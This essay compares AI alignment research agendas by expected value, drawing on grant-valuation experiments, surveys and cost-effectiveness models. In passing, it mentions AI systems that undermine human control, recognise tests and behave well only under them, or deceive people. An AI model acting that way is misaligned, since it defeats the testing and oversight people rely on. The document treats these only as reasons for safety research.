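# Published comparisons of AI alignment research agendas by expected value

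## What comparing research agendas by expected value requires

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even as the systems become more capable than the people who oversee them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why this is hard. People struggle to specify a goal that fully matches what they mean, and a system may fail to take on even a correctly specified goal in the intended way. If such a system were also much more intelligent than humans, it would have the advantage in any conflict of interests, and humanity could go extinct or permanently lose control of its future. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that AI behaviour that undermines human control is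 now a major challenge for safety testing, and treats this behaviour as an early warning.

A research agenda is a line of research with its own account of how it would make advanced AI safe. Many agendas deal with the AI systems that companies build today. Four others are less likely to succeed: formal methods, agent theory, brain emulation and human enhancement. These four compete for some of the same money and people but have almost nothing else in common. A funder could in principle choose among them by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible results, each weighted by its probability. The funder would need a deadline and, for each agenda, a chance of success, a guess about uptake, and estimates of effect and cost, all on scales that apply equally to proofs, theorems, brain scans and gene editing.

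### Four long shots

In formal methods, engineers describe a system mathematically and prove that it meets a stated specification. Dalrymple and colleagues would apply this to AI with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, that outsiders can audit. Success would lower risk because safety would no longer depend on testers finding the dangerous behaviour. If the world model is right, a proof covers inputs that nobody tried, even for a system that has learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Partial success could also help. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the idea of moving parts of what an AI system has learned into verified code, and notes that guarantees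 can apply to single modules. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on this agenda.

Agent theory, which its practitioners usually call agent foundations, is the mathematical and philosophical study of goals, decisions and reasoning in agents. *Agent foundations*, an essay from inside the field, compares it with the work of Alan Turing, who set out what computation is so that people could build better computers. Some of the hoped-for results are concrete. *My research agenda in agent foundations* lists a way to tell whether a trained system contains an agent, which evaluators could use on real systems, and a theory of how to confine a powerful system's effects to a chosen domain. *Our research agenda*, from Dovetail, a group that works on such theory, adds a plan to formalise the arguments that AI threatens human survival, because the informal versions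 give little precise guidance on how to proceed. The route from a theorem to a safer product is long, however, and Dovetail concedes in *How theory can help AI safety* that the field has trouble explaining it to outsiders.

Brain emulation means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain. Researchers would have to record brain activity, reconstruct the brain's wiring and model both digitally, according to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the announcement of a survey of the field. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) describes three ways emulations might make AI safer but doubts all of them. Copies of specific trusted people could supply far more trustworthy thinking during a dangerous period. Developers could start from an emulated human and raise its abilities, instead of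 aligning an artificial mind. Or researchers could study an emulation as a working example of human values. The physical task is enormous. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that mapping the wiring of a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons compared with a human brain's 86 billion, would cost $200–300 million for the imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the traced connections.

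Human enhancement here means raising human intelligence by biological or neurotechnological means so that people can better solve alignment. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, tsvibt (2024) sets the target at many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, a level that chance would produce about once in a trillion births. Such people might solve problems that defeat today's researchers. tsvibt favours germline engineering, in which a child grows from a cell whose genome carries many variants associated with high IQ. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) proposes that enhancement would also help indirectly, because a society with many geniuses would have less reason to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and smarter AI developers would be more likely to see the danger and stop.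 The 2024 overview also lists brain emulation as an enhancement method, though a riskier one than the rest, so anyone who adds the value of the enhancement agenda to that of the emulation agenda has to avoid counting some of it twice.

### From technical success to lower risk

An agenda can succeed on its own terms and leave the danger where it was. The proof technique may arrive after the systems that needed it, or companies may ignore it. A simple formula keeps these possibilities apart:

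risk reduction = P(technical success) × P(in time) × P(adopted) × reduction if adopted

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so P(in time) is the chance that the result comes early enough to matter, given that it comes at all. This factor greatly lowers the expected value of the two biological agendas. Schons, whom djbinder quotes, guesses that the first human brain emulation will come in the late 2040s, but allows for a further delay of 20 to 50 years. A commenter on *New cause area* (2026), a post in favour of human enhancement, points out that an enhanced child born today could not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years.

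Adoption is a factor because, as Dalrymple and colleagues say of AI safety generally, solving the technical problem is not enough unless the solution is used around the world. Reduction if adopted is the fall in the probability of catastrophe compared with a world in which the agenda had not succeeded, so it depends on how dangerous that world is. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% cannot credit any agenda with a reduction of 10 percentage points.

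Estimates for single programmes tend to come out small, so people who make them often count in basis points. A basis point of risk is one hundredth of a percentage point of the probability of catastrophe. Here are two programmes with invented numbers:

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $50 million | $500 million |
| P(technical success) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| P(in time) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
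| P(adopted) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Reduction if adopted | 2 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Risk reduction | 2 basis points | 2.5 basis points |
| Risk reduction per $10 million | 0.4 basis points | 0.05 basis points |

The three probabilities for Programme A multiply to 0.01, which reduces its possible 2 percentage points to 0.02, or 2 basis points. For Programme B they multiply to 0.0025, which leaves 2.5 basis points out of a possible 1,000. B does slightly more good in total, but A does eight times as much per dollar. To match A per dollar, B would have to deliver 20 basis points for its $500 million. If only its timing changed, its chance of arriving in time would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.8. That is a big change, but two people could well differ by that much if one expects dangerous AI in ten years and the other in fifty. They would then disagree about the ranking even if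 they agreed about the science.

The product also leaves out harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problems on the way to an emulation would be bad, because partial results would contribute to AI development long before anyone had a finished emulation. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), tsvibt collects reasons why enhancement, too, might raise the risk. An expected value has to count such outcomes as negative, and even small ones can matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Programme B has a 30% chance of producing partial results that add 0.1 percentage points to the risk. The expected harm is 3 basis points, which is more than the expected benefit.

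### What a basis point is worth

A funder can use a price per basis point to rule out some options. *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%*, a question put to effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and work), gives the example of asteroids. If the chance of an existential asteroid strike this century is one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point, then even eliminating that risk is worth no more than 1% of the price of a basis point. The proposal for a *.01% Fund* applied a similar idea to single projects, strongly favouring those that would cut existential risk by more than one basis point. Both invented programmes would qualify, at least before accounting for any harm they might do.

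The values used in ordinary public policy do not help much in choosing between Programmes A and B. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US policymakers place on a life, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Reducing the risk by one basis point is then worth $1,000 per person, or more than $300 billion for the United States. Programme A costs $25 million per basis point and Programme B $200 million, so both are worth funding by a wide margin. The calculation is useful for Jones's question, which is how much to spend on the risk altogether, but a funder who cannot pay for every worthwhile programme still has to decide which to fund first.

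### Total and marginal value

That decision depends on marginal value, the value added by the next unit of money or work. Dividing a programme's total value by its cost gives the average value per dollar instead. In research, the next dollar often adds less than the average, once the best people have grants and the obvious experiments are under way. It can also add more, if a project is useless until it reaches a certain size.

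djbinder's post on brain emulation contains a worked case with real, if very rough, inputs. It assumes that emulations could matter only if governments agreed on a global moratorium on further AI development, long enough for the slower technology to mature. djbinder gives a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle and, if they are, a 10% chance that geopolitics permits the moratorium. Spending $100 million before AGI arrives would bring emulations forward by about 0.3 months.

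The value of those 0.3 months depends on how fragile the moratorium is. The acceleration matters little if the moratorium is very stable, because the emulations arrive anyway, or if it is very unstable, because it collapses long before they do. Let *h* be the chance of collapse per month and *T* the number of months emulations take to build. The chance that an acceleration of Δ months makes the difference is then roughly Δ × *h* × e^(−*hT*), which is greatest when *h* = 1/*T*. With *T* at 12 months the maximum is about 0.9%, and djbinder settles on 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. Getting emulations before the collapse would, on a generous assumption, cut the risk by 1,000 basis points. Multiplying the factors gives 0.03 basis points for $100 million, or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars.

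The post repeats the calculation for other budgets. The result is 1.5 basis points per billion dollars at $10 million and 0.05 at $1 billion, so the estimate for the same agenda, under the same assumptions, varies thirtyfold with the budget. These figures are averages over each whole budget. The total reductions are 0.015, 0.03 and 0.05 basis points for budgets of $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, so going from $100 million to $1 billion buys only another 0.02 basis points, or about 0.02 per billion. A donor deciding whether to make that increase needs this marginal rate, which is less than a tenth of the 0.3 per billion that the post gives for the $100 million investment.

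### What counts as a comparison

Many publications that cover several agendas only describe who works on what and how those researchers think it will help. Others rate agendas on a scale, as a 2025 expert survey did for importance and tractability. But a score of 16 does not mean twice the value of a score of 8, and a five-point scale can hide large relative differences between long shots. Suppose Programme A has a 10% chance of technical success and Programme B has a 5% chance, but B would do five times as much good if people adopted it. A respondent might give both the lowest mark for tractability. Probability estimates would show that A is twice as likely to succeed, but only an expected value combines that likelihood with how much good each programme would do.

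A comparison of research agendas by expected value should judge every agenda on the same outcome, such as existential catastrophe from AI before a given date. Enhancement might also help to cure diseases, but a ranking that counts those cures while judging formal methods only on catastrophe uses different outcomes for the two agendas. The comparison should also use the same unit for every agenda, whether basis points or multiples of a reference project.

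A comparison also needs a stated budget and period. *New cause area* estimates that getting strong enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 would cut existential risk by "a percentage point or something", or about 100 basis points. That can't be compared with djbinder's 0.3 basis points per billion dollars without knowing how much it would cost to get enhancement ten years sooner.

The remaining test is whether a comparison covers dissimilar agendas, and djbinder's estimate fails it by covering only brain emulation. This test matters because similar agendas are much easier to compare. Two methods for verifying the same kind of AI system face nearly the same deadline and the same reluctant companies, so those factors cancel and a judge can rank the methods on technical promise and cost. Almost nothing cancels between a verifier and a generation of enhanced children, so the judge has to estimate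 every factor in the formula.

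## The case for numerical estimates, and the experiments that tried them

People who want funders to estimate all these factors know that the estimates will be poor, but they argue that funders already make the same judgements without writing them down. A funder who gives $10 million to Programme B instead of Programme A has acted as though the money would do at least as much good there, whether the decision came from arithmetic or instinct. If the funder writes out the arithmetic, other people can find the number they disagree with.

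The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, gave similar reasons when it commissioned cost-effectiveness models of AI safety programmes in 2023. It said that an explicit model shows which assumptions a decision depends on, and therefore what would be most useful to find out, and that two organisations that disagree can compare their models to find where they differ. CAIS also warned that a model may be built to answer the wrong question or contain mistakes, that it leaves out effects that are hard to quantify, and that people may take its results too literally.

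### Fifteen documents compared in pairs

Without numbers, people may not notice that they disagree. Two grantmakers can both call an agenda promising when one means twice as good as the alternative and the other means a thousand times as good. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere tested how much such judgements differ. Six researchers each spent one to two hours valuing 15 pieces of research, which ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two pieces at a time, and they entered how many times as valuable one was as the other. These estimates are called relative values because they express one project's worth as a multiple of another's, not in an absolute unit.

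The app prevented anyone from ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, but the multiples could still contradict one another. Misha Yagudin, one of the six, valued document M at 2 times L, L at 100 times K, and K at 2 times J. Those multiples make M worth 400 times J, but Yagudin put it at 33 times J when comparing the two directly. For another pair of documents, one route through the comparisons gave a multiple of 10 and another gave 50,000. Sempere combined conflicting results by taking their geometric mean. For example, if three routes make a document worth 60, 20 and 25 times the reference document, the combined value is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31.

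The six agreed fairly well on how to rank the documents but not on how much more valuable one was than another. Fin Moorhouse's estimates spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from the least to the most valuable document, while Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6. A funder comparing expected values needs to know the size of these differences to weigh them against differences in cost.

Sempere had hoped to turn the group's average into a unit of research value, which forecasters could use to predict how valuable the group would find new projects. After seeing the results, Sempere preferred to improve the method first. More time might have helped, since Leech paid particular attention to consistency and was generally consistent. Sempere also guessed that funders are about as inconsistent as the six researchers. The experiment did not test funders, but Sempere expected the participants to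 direct a total of several million dollars through their advice and influence.

### Nine grants, valued twice

Sempere tried again in 2022 with real grants and a more careful procedure, in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, had made nine AI safety grants of more than $10,000 in 2018, ranging from $100,000 to $1,145,000. Six researchers, four of whom had taken part in the earlier experiment, estimated how much good each grant had done compared with a world in which Open Philanthropy had not made it. That can be less than the value of the project, because the project might have found the money elsewhere.

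Participants first used the app again, this time entering ranges instead of single numbers. They then built a tree of estimates, comparing the grants in each category with one reference grant, and the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. One participant also estimated that a year of Christiano's work reduced existential risk by 0.03%, or 3 basis points, which gave every grant lower in that person's tree an absolute value in basis points too. If the estimate for Christiano is wrong, the values of all the grants are wrong by the same factor. Their ranking stays the same, but a funder could be badly misled about whether any of them was worth the money.

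The two methods often gave incompatible answers. Five people used both methods on all nine grants, and in 19 of the 45 resulting pairs of estimates, the two ranges did not overlap. Each range was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, so one person's two ranges for the same grant should rarely fail to overlap. The most consistent participant had one non-overlapping pair out of nine, and the least consistent had six. Sempere thought the ranges were generally too narrow, since many spanned only a factor of ten. Some participants may have estimated a grant's expected value instead of its actual value, because the instructions did not make clear which to estimate. A narrower range can be reasonable for an expected value, which already averages over the possible outcomes.

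Participants then compared their two results and gave a best guess. About a month after the first estimates, they discussed the grants for an hour and divided roughly 100 units of value among them. This time participants' ranges mostly overlapped. For the first grant on the list, the narrowest range was 48 to 90 and the widest was 0.1 to 1,000, and all six included the values from 48 to 54.

That is a lenient standard of agreement, because a range of 0.1 to 1,000 would overlap with almost any other positive estimate. The published tables of best guesses before and after the discussion are also hard to compare, because the first shows means and the second shows medians. Sempere regards the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy. Pooling knowledge should lead people to agree, but social pressure can too. Sempere suggests testing whether the group moved towards the truth by asking another group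 to value the same grants independently.

Many participants gave most of the value to one grant. One of them assigned 71% of the total to Oxford University's research on the global politics of AI, which made it 3.3 times as valuable as the next best. Some grants struck many participants as nearly worthless, and participants disagreed about how much harm grants could have done. Negative values also caused a technical problem, because Sempere was combining estimates with a geometric mean, which works only for positive numbers. A comparison that included brain emulation would have the same problem, since some people believe research on it does more harm than good.

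The experiment took 20 to 40 hours of work, which Sempere puts at 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. If effective altruist funders make 300 to 1,000 grants a year, valuing all of them this way would take the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time workers, so the time required is not much of an objection to these quick estimates. But Sempere recommends them only for minor decisions, and for more important ones would rather model the steps by which a project is supposed to have its effect.

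None of this is a comparison of research agendas. The recipients included a series of policy seminars, a fellowship programme for AI researchers and a university project on the security of machine learning. Even the $150,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a centre of agent theory, paid for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work, so its score could be high or low regardless of the prospects of agent theory. The participants were also judging past results, while a funder choosing among long shots has to judge what each might achieve.

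### The GovAI chain

Sempere illustrates the slower method with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Oxford group behind the grant on global politics. The example starts with a 12% chance that someone builds AGI before 2030. If so, there is a 30% chance that it is built in Britain, and if it is, a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it. AGI would then have a 50% chance of going well, which GovAI's efforts raise to 55%.

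The benefit is the chance that this situation arises, multiplied by the 5 percentage points that GovAI adds:

0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 16.2 basis points

Sempere's published answer of 8.1 basis points includes an extra factor of one half, apparently the initial 50% chance that AGI goes well. That factor should not be there, because the increase from 50% to 55% is already the whole difference that GovAI makes.

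Sempere then replaced the single numbers with probability distributions. The chance of AGI before 2030, for instance, became a range of 1% to 30%, and GovAI's improvement became 0.1 to 10 percentage points. The published result is 52 basis points, but the four distributions as printed have means of about 0.09, 0.25, 0.89 and 0.026, which multiply to 0.00052, or 5.2 basis points. The published figure seems to be ten times too high. Sempere later uses a different figure, 72 basis points, to put a price on GovAI's work.

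| Version of the GovAI estimate | Basis points |
|---|---|
| Single numbers, as published | 8.1 |
| Single numbers, without the extra factor of one half | 16.2 |
| Distributions, as published | 52 |
| Distributions, recomputed from the printed inputs | about 5.2 |
| Figure used to price GovAI's work | 72 |

Sempere attributes the rise from 8.1 to 52 to the variation one should expect in such estimates. When recomputed, the distributions give a lower value than the single numbers, because Sempere chose less favourable inputs the second time, including a mean improvement of 2.6 percentage points instead of 5. Replacing single numbers with distributions that have the same means does not change the expected value, since the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means, but it does show how uncertain the answer is. With the printed inputs, the median is about 1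 basis point, and the middle 90% of the distribution runs from about 0.06 to about 20. A small chance of a large effect accounts for much of the mean.

The mistakes do not overturn Sempere's conclusion that GovAI was an outstanding opportunity. At $100 million per basis point, the low end of Sempere's price range, 5.2 basis points would be worth $520 million, more than a thousand times the $429,770 that Oxford received. A tenfold error would not close that gap, but it could reverse the ranking of two agendas whose estimates are within a factor of ten of each other. A funder who picks the highest of many noisy estimates will also tend to pick one that is too high.

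The example also supports explicit estimates, because anyone with a calculator can find these mistakes, while nobody can check in the same way how a participant arrived at 71% of the total value. Sempere prefers chains for important decisions for this reason. But visible inputs can still be weak. The 5 percentage points rest mostly on the fact that Allan Dafoe, who had led GovAI, now held a senior post in strategy and governance at DeepMind. Sempere called this method very crude and could imagine a better estimate being below half a point or above five.

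A chain covers only the route that its builder wrote down, so this one leaves out any value GovAI would have if AGI comes from another country or arrives after 2030. The estimate also depends heavily on the chance of AGI before 2030, a belief that has nothing to do with GovAI. Raising that chance from 12% to 60% and changing nothing else would raise the estimate from 16.2 basis points to 81. The same change would lower the estimate for brain emulation, since emulations would probably come too late.

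### The value of one more researcher

Grantmakers may find it easier to think in terms of people than basis points. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker, used a researcher as the unit in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*. Alexander invited blog readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in AI grantmaking, to take part. Of the 61 who responded, he disqualified 11, mostly for failing a question that checked whether they had understood the task, leaving 50.

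The unit was one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a training programme like MATS. Alexander avoided dollars because a dollar's value could differ greatly between people who manage very different amounts of money. But the list of goods included $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values, and the median answers implied that a researcher was worth $125,000. Alexander warns that the estimates behind this median varied widely and recommends the results only as a very rough starting point.

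Commenters worked out further exchange rates from the medians. Converted to the survey's unit, some of them are:

| Good | Value in researchers |
|---|---|
| One typical policy worker | 0.7 |
| One AI journalist | 1.2 |
| One good maker of explanatory videos | 2 |
| One technical AI academic | 5 |
| One extraordinary policy worker | 15 |
| Improving a big AI company's safety orientation by 5 percentage points | 20 |
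| Improving US AI policy by 5 percentage points | 65 |

The strongest objection was to the last row. At $125,000 each, 65 researchers are worth about $8.1 million, and one commenter found it extremely implausible that a 5% improvement in US government policy, which can bind all the leading AI companies, was worth so little. Alexander mostly agreed, but said in the estimate's defence that the best AI think tanks seemed fairly influential and were asking for grants of $2–5 million, so perhaps a grantmaker with another $8 million could improve policy that much.

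Another commenter thought "5%" was too badly defined for any answer to mean much. It could mean a 5% improvement in government competence on AI risk that was close to zero, which would be easy to get. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* instead defined it as a shift in the range of possible US policies that moved the centre from the 50th to the 55th percentile of good outcomes, by the respondent's own idea of good. After being told this, the commenter saw little difference between policies at those two levels and would probably still have chosen the 32.5 video makers that the survey's medians equated with the policy change. Even with the definition, then, the sceptics disagreed about whether the median was too low.

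The unit is also vague. One reader noted that the value of people who fit the description of an exceptional technical researcher may vary by a factor of more than 10,000. The same reader pointed out that $100,000, Alexander's rounded value for an ordinary researcher, is four to five times the cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort. Another commenter replied that this does not by itself justify expanding MATS. Alexander had asked about a typical graduate, but the next person admitted would usually be weaker, so average and marginal value again differ. Other people have also often paid for much of a participant's earlier training.

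However, a commenter who analysed the data found that support for policy work, for outreach and for technical work formed three fairly clear clusters. This suggests that respondents had stable preferences among types of work, though it does not show that those preferences were right. Alexander found that separating respondents with policy experience from those with technical experience made little difference to the results.

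A few questions came closer to comparing agendas, because they were about a year of work by technical researchers in different fields. But someone can value a year's work in a field without estimating how likely the field is to succeed, or when. And the $125,000 is for a researcher with no stated agenda, so it applies equally to someone who proves theorems about agents and someone who tests chatbots.

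### Research years weighted by topic

CAIS did give different topics different values. Its models measure programmes that bring people into AI safety research, such as courses, prizes and workshops, in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the effort to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling an AI system. The models add up each participant's future work over 60 years:

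QARYs = researcher type × ability × sum over time of (research time × topic relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI)

A professor counts as 10 scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. The benefit of a programme is the number of QARYs its participants produce minus the number they would have produced without it. One baseline is a grant that pays a scientist of ten times average ability to work for a year on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in an AI system. CAIS considers this topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying ability by relevance gives 100 QARYs, which the remaining adjustments reduce to 84.

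| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One scientist working on trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

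CAIS did not conclude that it should put all its money into social events, which are hard to expand. The models also leave out the Atlas Fellowship's aims other than technical research.

The weight given to a topic can affect an estimate more than anything about the programme. CAIS modelled a hypothetical prize for work on power aversion, which means making AI systems disinclined to seek power, and gave that topic a relevance of 100, ten times that of trojans. The hypothetical prize would cost $15,000 less than the trojan prize but produce 490 QARYs instead of 26. The two prizes otherwise differ only in topic, so the whole increase comes from the weights.

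CAIS set these weights by its own judgement. For each programme, it asked people with direct experience what participants worked on before and afterwards, then multiplied the proportions by its own relevance scores for the topics. For example, it assumed that before the trojan prize, the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered spent half their research time on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, giving an average of 5.05. The prize then moved 2% of their work to trojans, which raised the average to 5.15. The lasting benefit of the prize depends on that difference of 0.1. CAIS admitted that it had thought only briefly about most of its inputs, and warned that two plausible views about the relevance of topics could change the final estimate more than a thousandfold.

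One reader of the results asked where the practitioners' beliefs had come from, and said the process turned intuitions into decisions without giving outsiders much reason to share those intuitions. CAIS replied that the programmes' estimated effects on what people work on differed only by a factor of about two, so other differences, such as cost per participant, explained most of the ranking. That reply works for programmes that lead people to work on the same few topics, but it would not help in comparing formal methods with brain emulation, where people disagree about how much the two differ in relevance.

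Timing also has a large effect. CAIS treats research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today, reasoning that early work can shape a young field. At that rate, a year of research now is worth six years of research eight years from now. If each year's delay instead made research 20% more valuable, perhaps because better AI systems would be available to study, a year of research now would be worth only 0.23 years of research eight years from now. Whether programmes for students rank above those for professionals depends on the rate chosen. The rate would be decisive for human enhancement, because if an enhanced child needs at least 20 years to become a researcher, CAIS's discount reduces the value of their first year of work to at most about 1% of a year's work today.

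CAIS chose QARYs over basis points because it could estimate the number of researchers and their topics more easily than the effect of their work on catastrophe. QARYs therefore assign no value to the work of people who are not researchers, such as politicians. The models also take the relative value of research topics as an input and estimate the value of workshops and prizes. None of the four long shots is among the topics whose weights produce the results above. To add them, CAIS would have to decide how many times as relevant a year of agent theory is as a year of work on adversarial robustness, or find a better basis for the number, such as an expert survey like the one in 2025.

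## Published ratings that cover formal methods, agent theory and brain emulation together

*Expert Survey* (2025) appears to be the closest published attempt at comparing formal methods, agent theory and brain emulation. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research into AI reliability and security, including these three. They wanted to help funders find the areas where an extra dollar would reduce risk the most, and they describe their study as the first to rank expert opinion across the whole technical field.

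The survey team invited 515 researchers, starting with those who wrote the papers the team had chosen as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people rated at least one area. Respondents picked which of 20 categories matched their expertise, then rated the areas within those categories and could skip any they did not know well. They made 546 assessments, about ten per respondent but only about five per area.

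Respondents rated each area's importance and tractability by scoring their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and using the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, where severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an additional $10 million over the next two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied an area's average importance by its average tractability to get a promise score, with a maximum of 25. They ranked 76 areas and left out 29 that had two or fewer ratings on either question.

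| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise score | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 1 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 53 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 54 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 59 |
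| Causal incentives | 2.90 | 2.90 | 8.41 | 71 |
| Analysis of how training algorithms find solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 76 |

Two of these areas, verifiable architectures and formal verification, are formal methods. Verifiable architectures are AI systems designed from the start so that engineers can prove things about them, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Work on formal verification includes proving that small changes to an AI model's input cannot make it give a wrong answer. Decision theory, embedded agency and causal incentives are close to agent theory. Embedded agency is the study of how an agent can reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Research on causal incentives uses models of cause and effect to determine what an agent has reason to do.

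O'Brien and colleagues conclude that experts prefer practical evaluation to theory. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms, including tests of whether AI systems can deceive people or help them build weapons. But the theoretical work at the bottom of the ranking is mostly mathematics about why deep learning succeeds. Verifiable architectures are slightly below the middle, decision theory and formal verification are in the third quarter, and embedded agency is near the top of the last quarter.

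### Twelve opinions on verifiable AI

Verifiable architectures also divided respondents more than any other area. O'Brien and colleagues measure disagreement by variance, the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. Verifiable architectures had a combined variance of 2.80 for the two questions. Among the areas they highlight, detecting hidden capabilities in AI models had the most agreement, with a variance of 0.29.

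Twelve people rated verifiable architectures on both tractability and importance, few enough that readers can nearly work out the individual answers from the published figures. For tractability, only one set of twelve whole-number ratings fits the mean and variance. Five people strongly agreed that $10 million would bring significant progress, one agreed, two were neutral, one disagreed and three strongly disagreed. For importance, two sets fit. In both, at least seven people gave the highest rating, three or four disagreed or strongly disagreed, and nobody was neutral.

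Most experts thought verifiable architectures were extremely important, but a minority thought that solving the area would not do much for safety. The average importance of 3.92, just short of "agree", therefore matches neither group's view. A funder would put the area among the most important in the survey or near the bottom, depending on whether they trust the majority or the minority.

The ranks are very uncertain because there are so few ratings. If answers to the two questions were independent, the promise score of 13.06 would have a standard error of about 2.5 points and a 95% range of roughly 8 to 18, which spans about 10th to about 72nd place. That range reflects only chance variation, as if the twelve raters were a random sample of experts, although about 90% of the people invited to the survey did not respond.

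The differences between formal methods and agent theory are smaller still. Decision theory is 0.04 points ahead of formal verification, and one respondent could have reversed the order by rating formal verification one point higher on tractability. Embedded agency would have overtaken both if one of its 11 raters had rated it two points higher on importance and one point higher on tractability. The survey therefore gives a funder almost no basis for choosing between formal methods and agent theory.

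The top score, for forecasting new capabilities, has even less support. Three people rated the area's importance and four rated its tractability, just enough for it to be ranked. Detecting hidden capabilities, which came sixth, is a much better example of agreement among the surveyed experts, with 16 ratings on each question and little disagreement.

### Specialists judging their own fields

People who rate only the areas they know are often rating work they do themselves or hope to see funded. O'Brien and colleagues asked all respondents to rate only areas they knew, hoping this would at least spread the bias evenly. The survey was anonymous, so they could not check whether it did, and they suggest that future surveys ask respondents which areas they work in.

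If every group of specialists rated its own field half a point too high, most areas would keep roughly the same place in the ranking. The ranking becomes less reliable if some groups are more self-critical than others, or if a category attracts sceptics as well as practitioners. Clearly, not everyone who rated verifiable architectures was promoting them.

This makes some comparisons within the survey more reliable than others. Formal methods and agent theory were both in the category on theoretical foundations and provable safety. Each area in that category had 10 to 12 ratings, probably from mostly the same people, so a harsh or generous rater would have affected both agendas' scores. But only four people rated the tests of AI systems' hacking abilities, which came fifth, and they may have been a different group with different standards. The gap of more than seven points between those tests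 and formal verification could partly reflect how the two groups use a five-point scale.

### Ten million dollars and two years

O'Brien and colleagues say their definitions may have put long-term research at a disadvantage, especially research that needs more than $10 million. They chose the budget and period to inform decisions about near-term marginal contributions, not what they call "grand-challenge"-style bets. All four long shots are bets of that kind. Someone could believe agent theory will eventually make AI safe and still disagree that two years of extra funding would produce measurable progress.

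However, the budget and the deadline applied only to tractability. Respondents rated importance by how much a solution would help if researchers found it and developers used it, however long that took. If O'Brien and colleagues had ranked areas by importance alone, formal verification would have risen from 54th to 43rd, but verifiable architectures only from 45th to 41st, decision theory from 53rd to 51st and embedded agency from 59th to 58th. On average, respondents rated the value of success in these areas lower than specialists in 40 other areas rated success in theirs.

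The survey also separately lists difficult but important areas for funders with more money or time. Most of these areas concern security, such as protecting the files that contain a trained model. Every area on this list had an average importance of at least 4, but no area in formal methods or agent theory did. The short deadline therefore explains only part of the low ranking of formal methods and agent theory.

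The tractability ratings are also going out of date. The two years respondents considered end in early 2027, and O'Brien and colleagues noted in May 2025 that new reasoning models had already raised problems the survey did not cover. The importance ratings may stay current longer, since they depend less on what researchers can do at a given time.

### Brain emulation without a score

Brain emulation was one of the 29 areas with too few ratings to rank. The other three areas in its category, which covered the safety of systems other than large language models, were robotics, computer vision and reinforcement learning. They also got too few ratings, even though O'Brien and colleagues sent 45 extra invitations in February 2025 to experts in neglected categories. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science, so few are likely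 to have felt qualified to judge brain emulation.

The score is missing rather than low, so readers can't infer from it how neuroscientists, or people who want to use emulations to make AI safer, would have answered.

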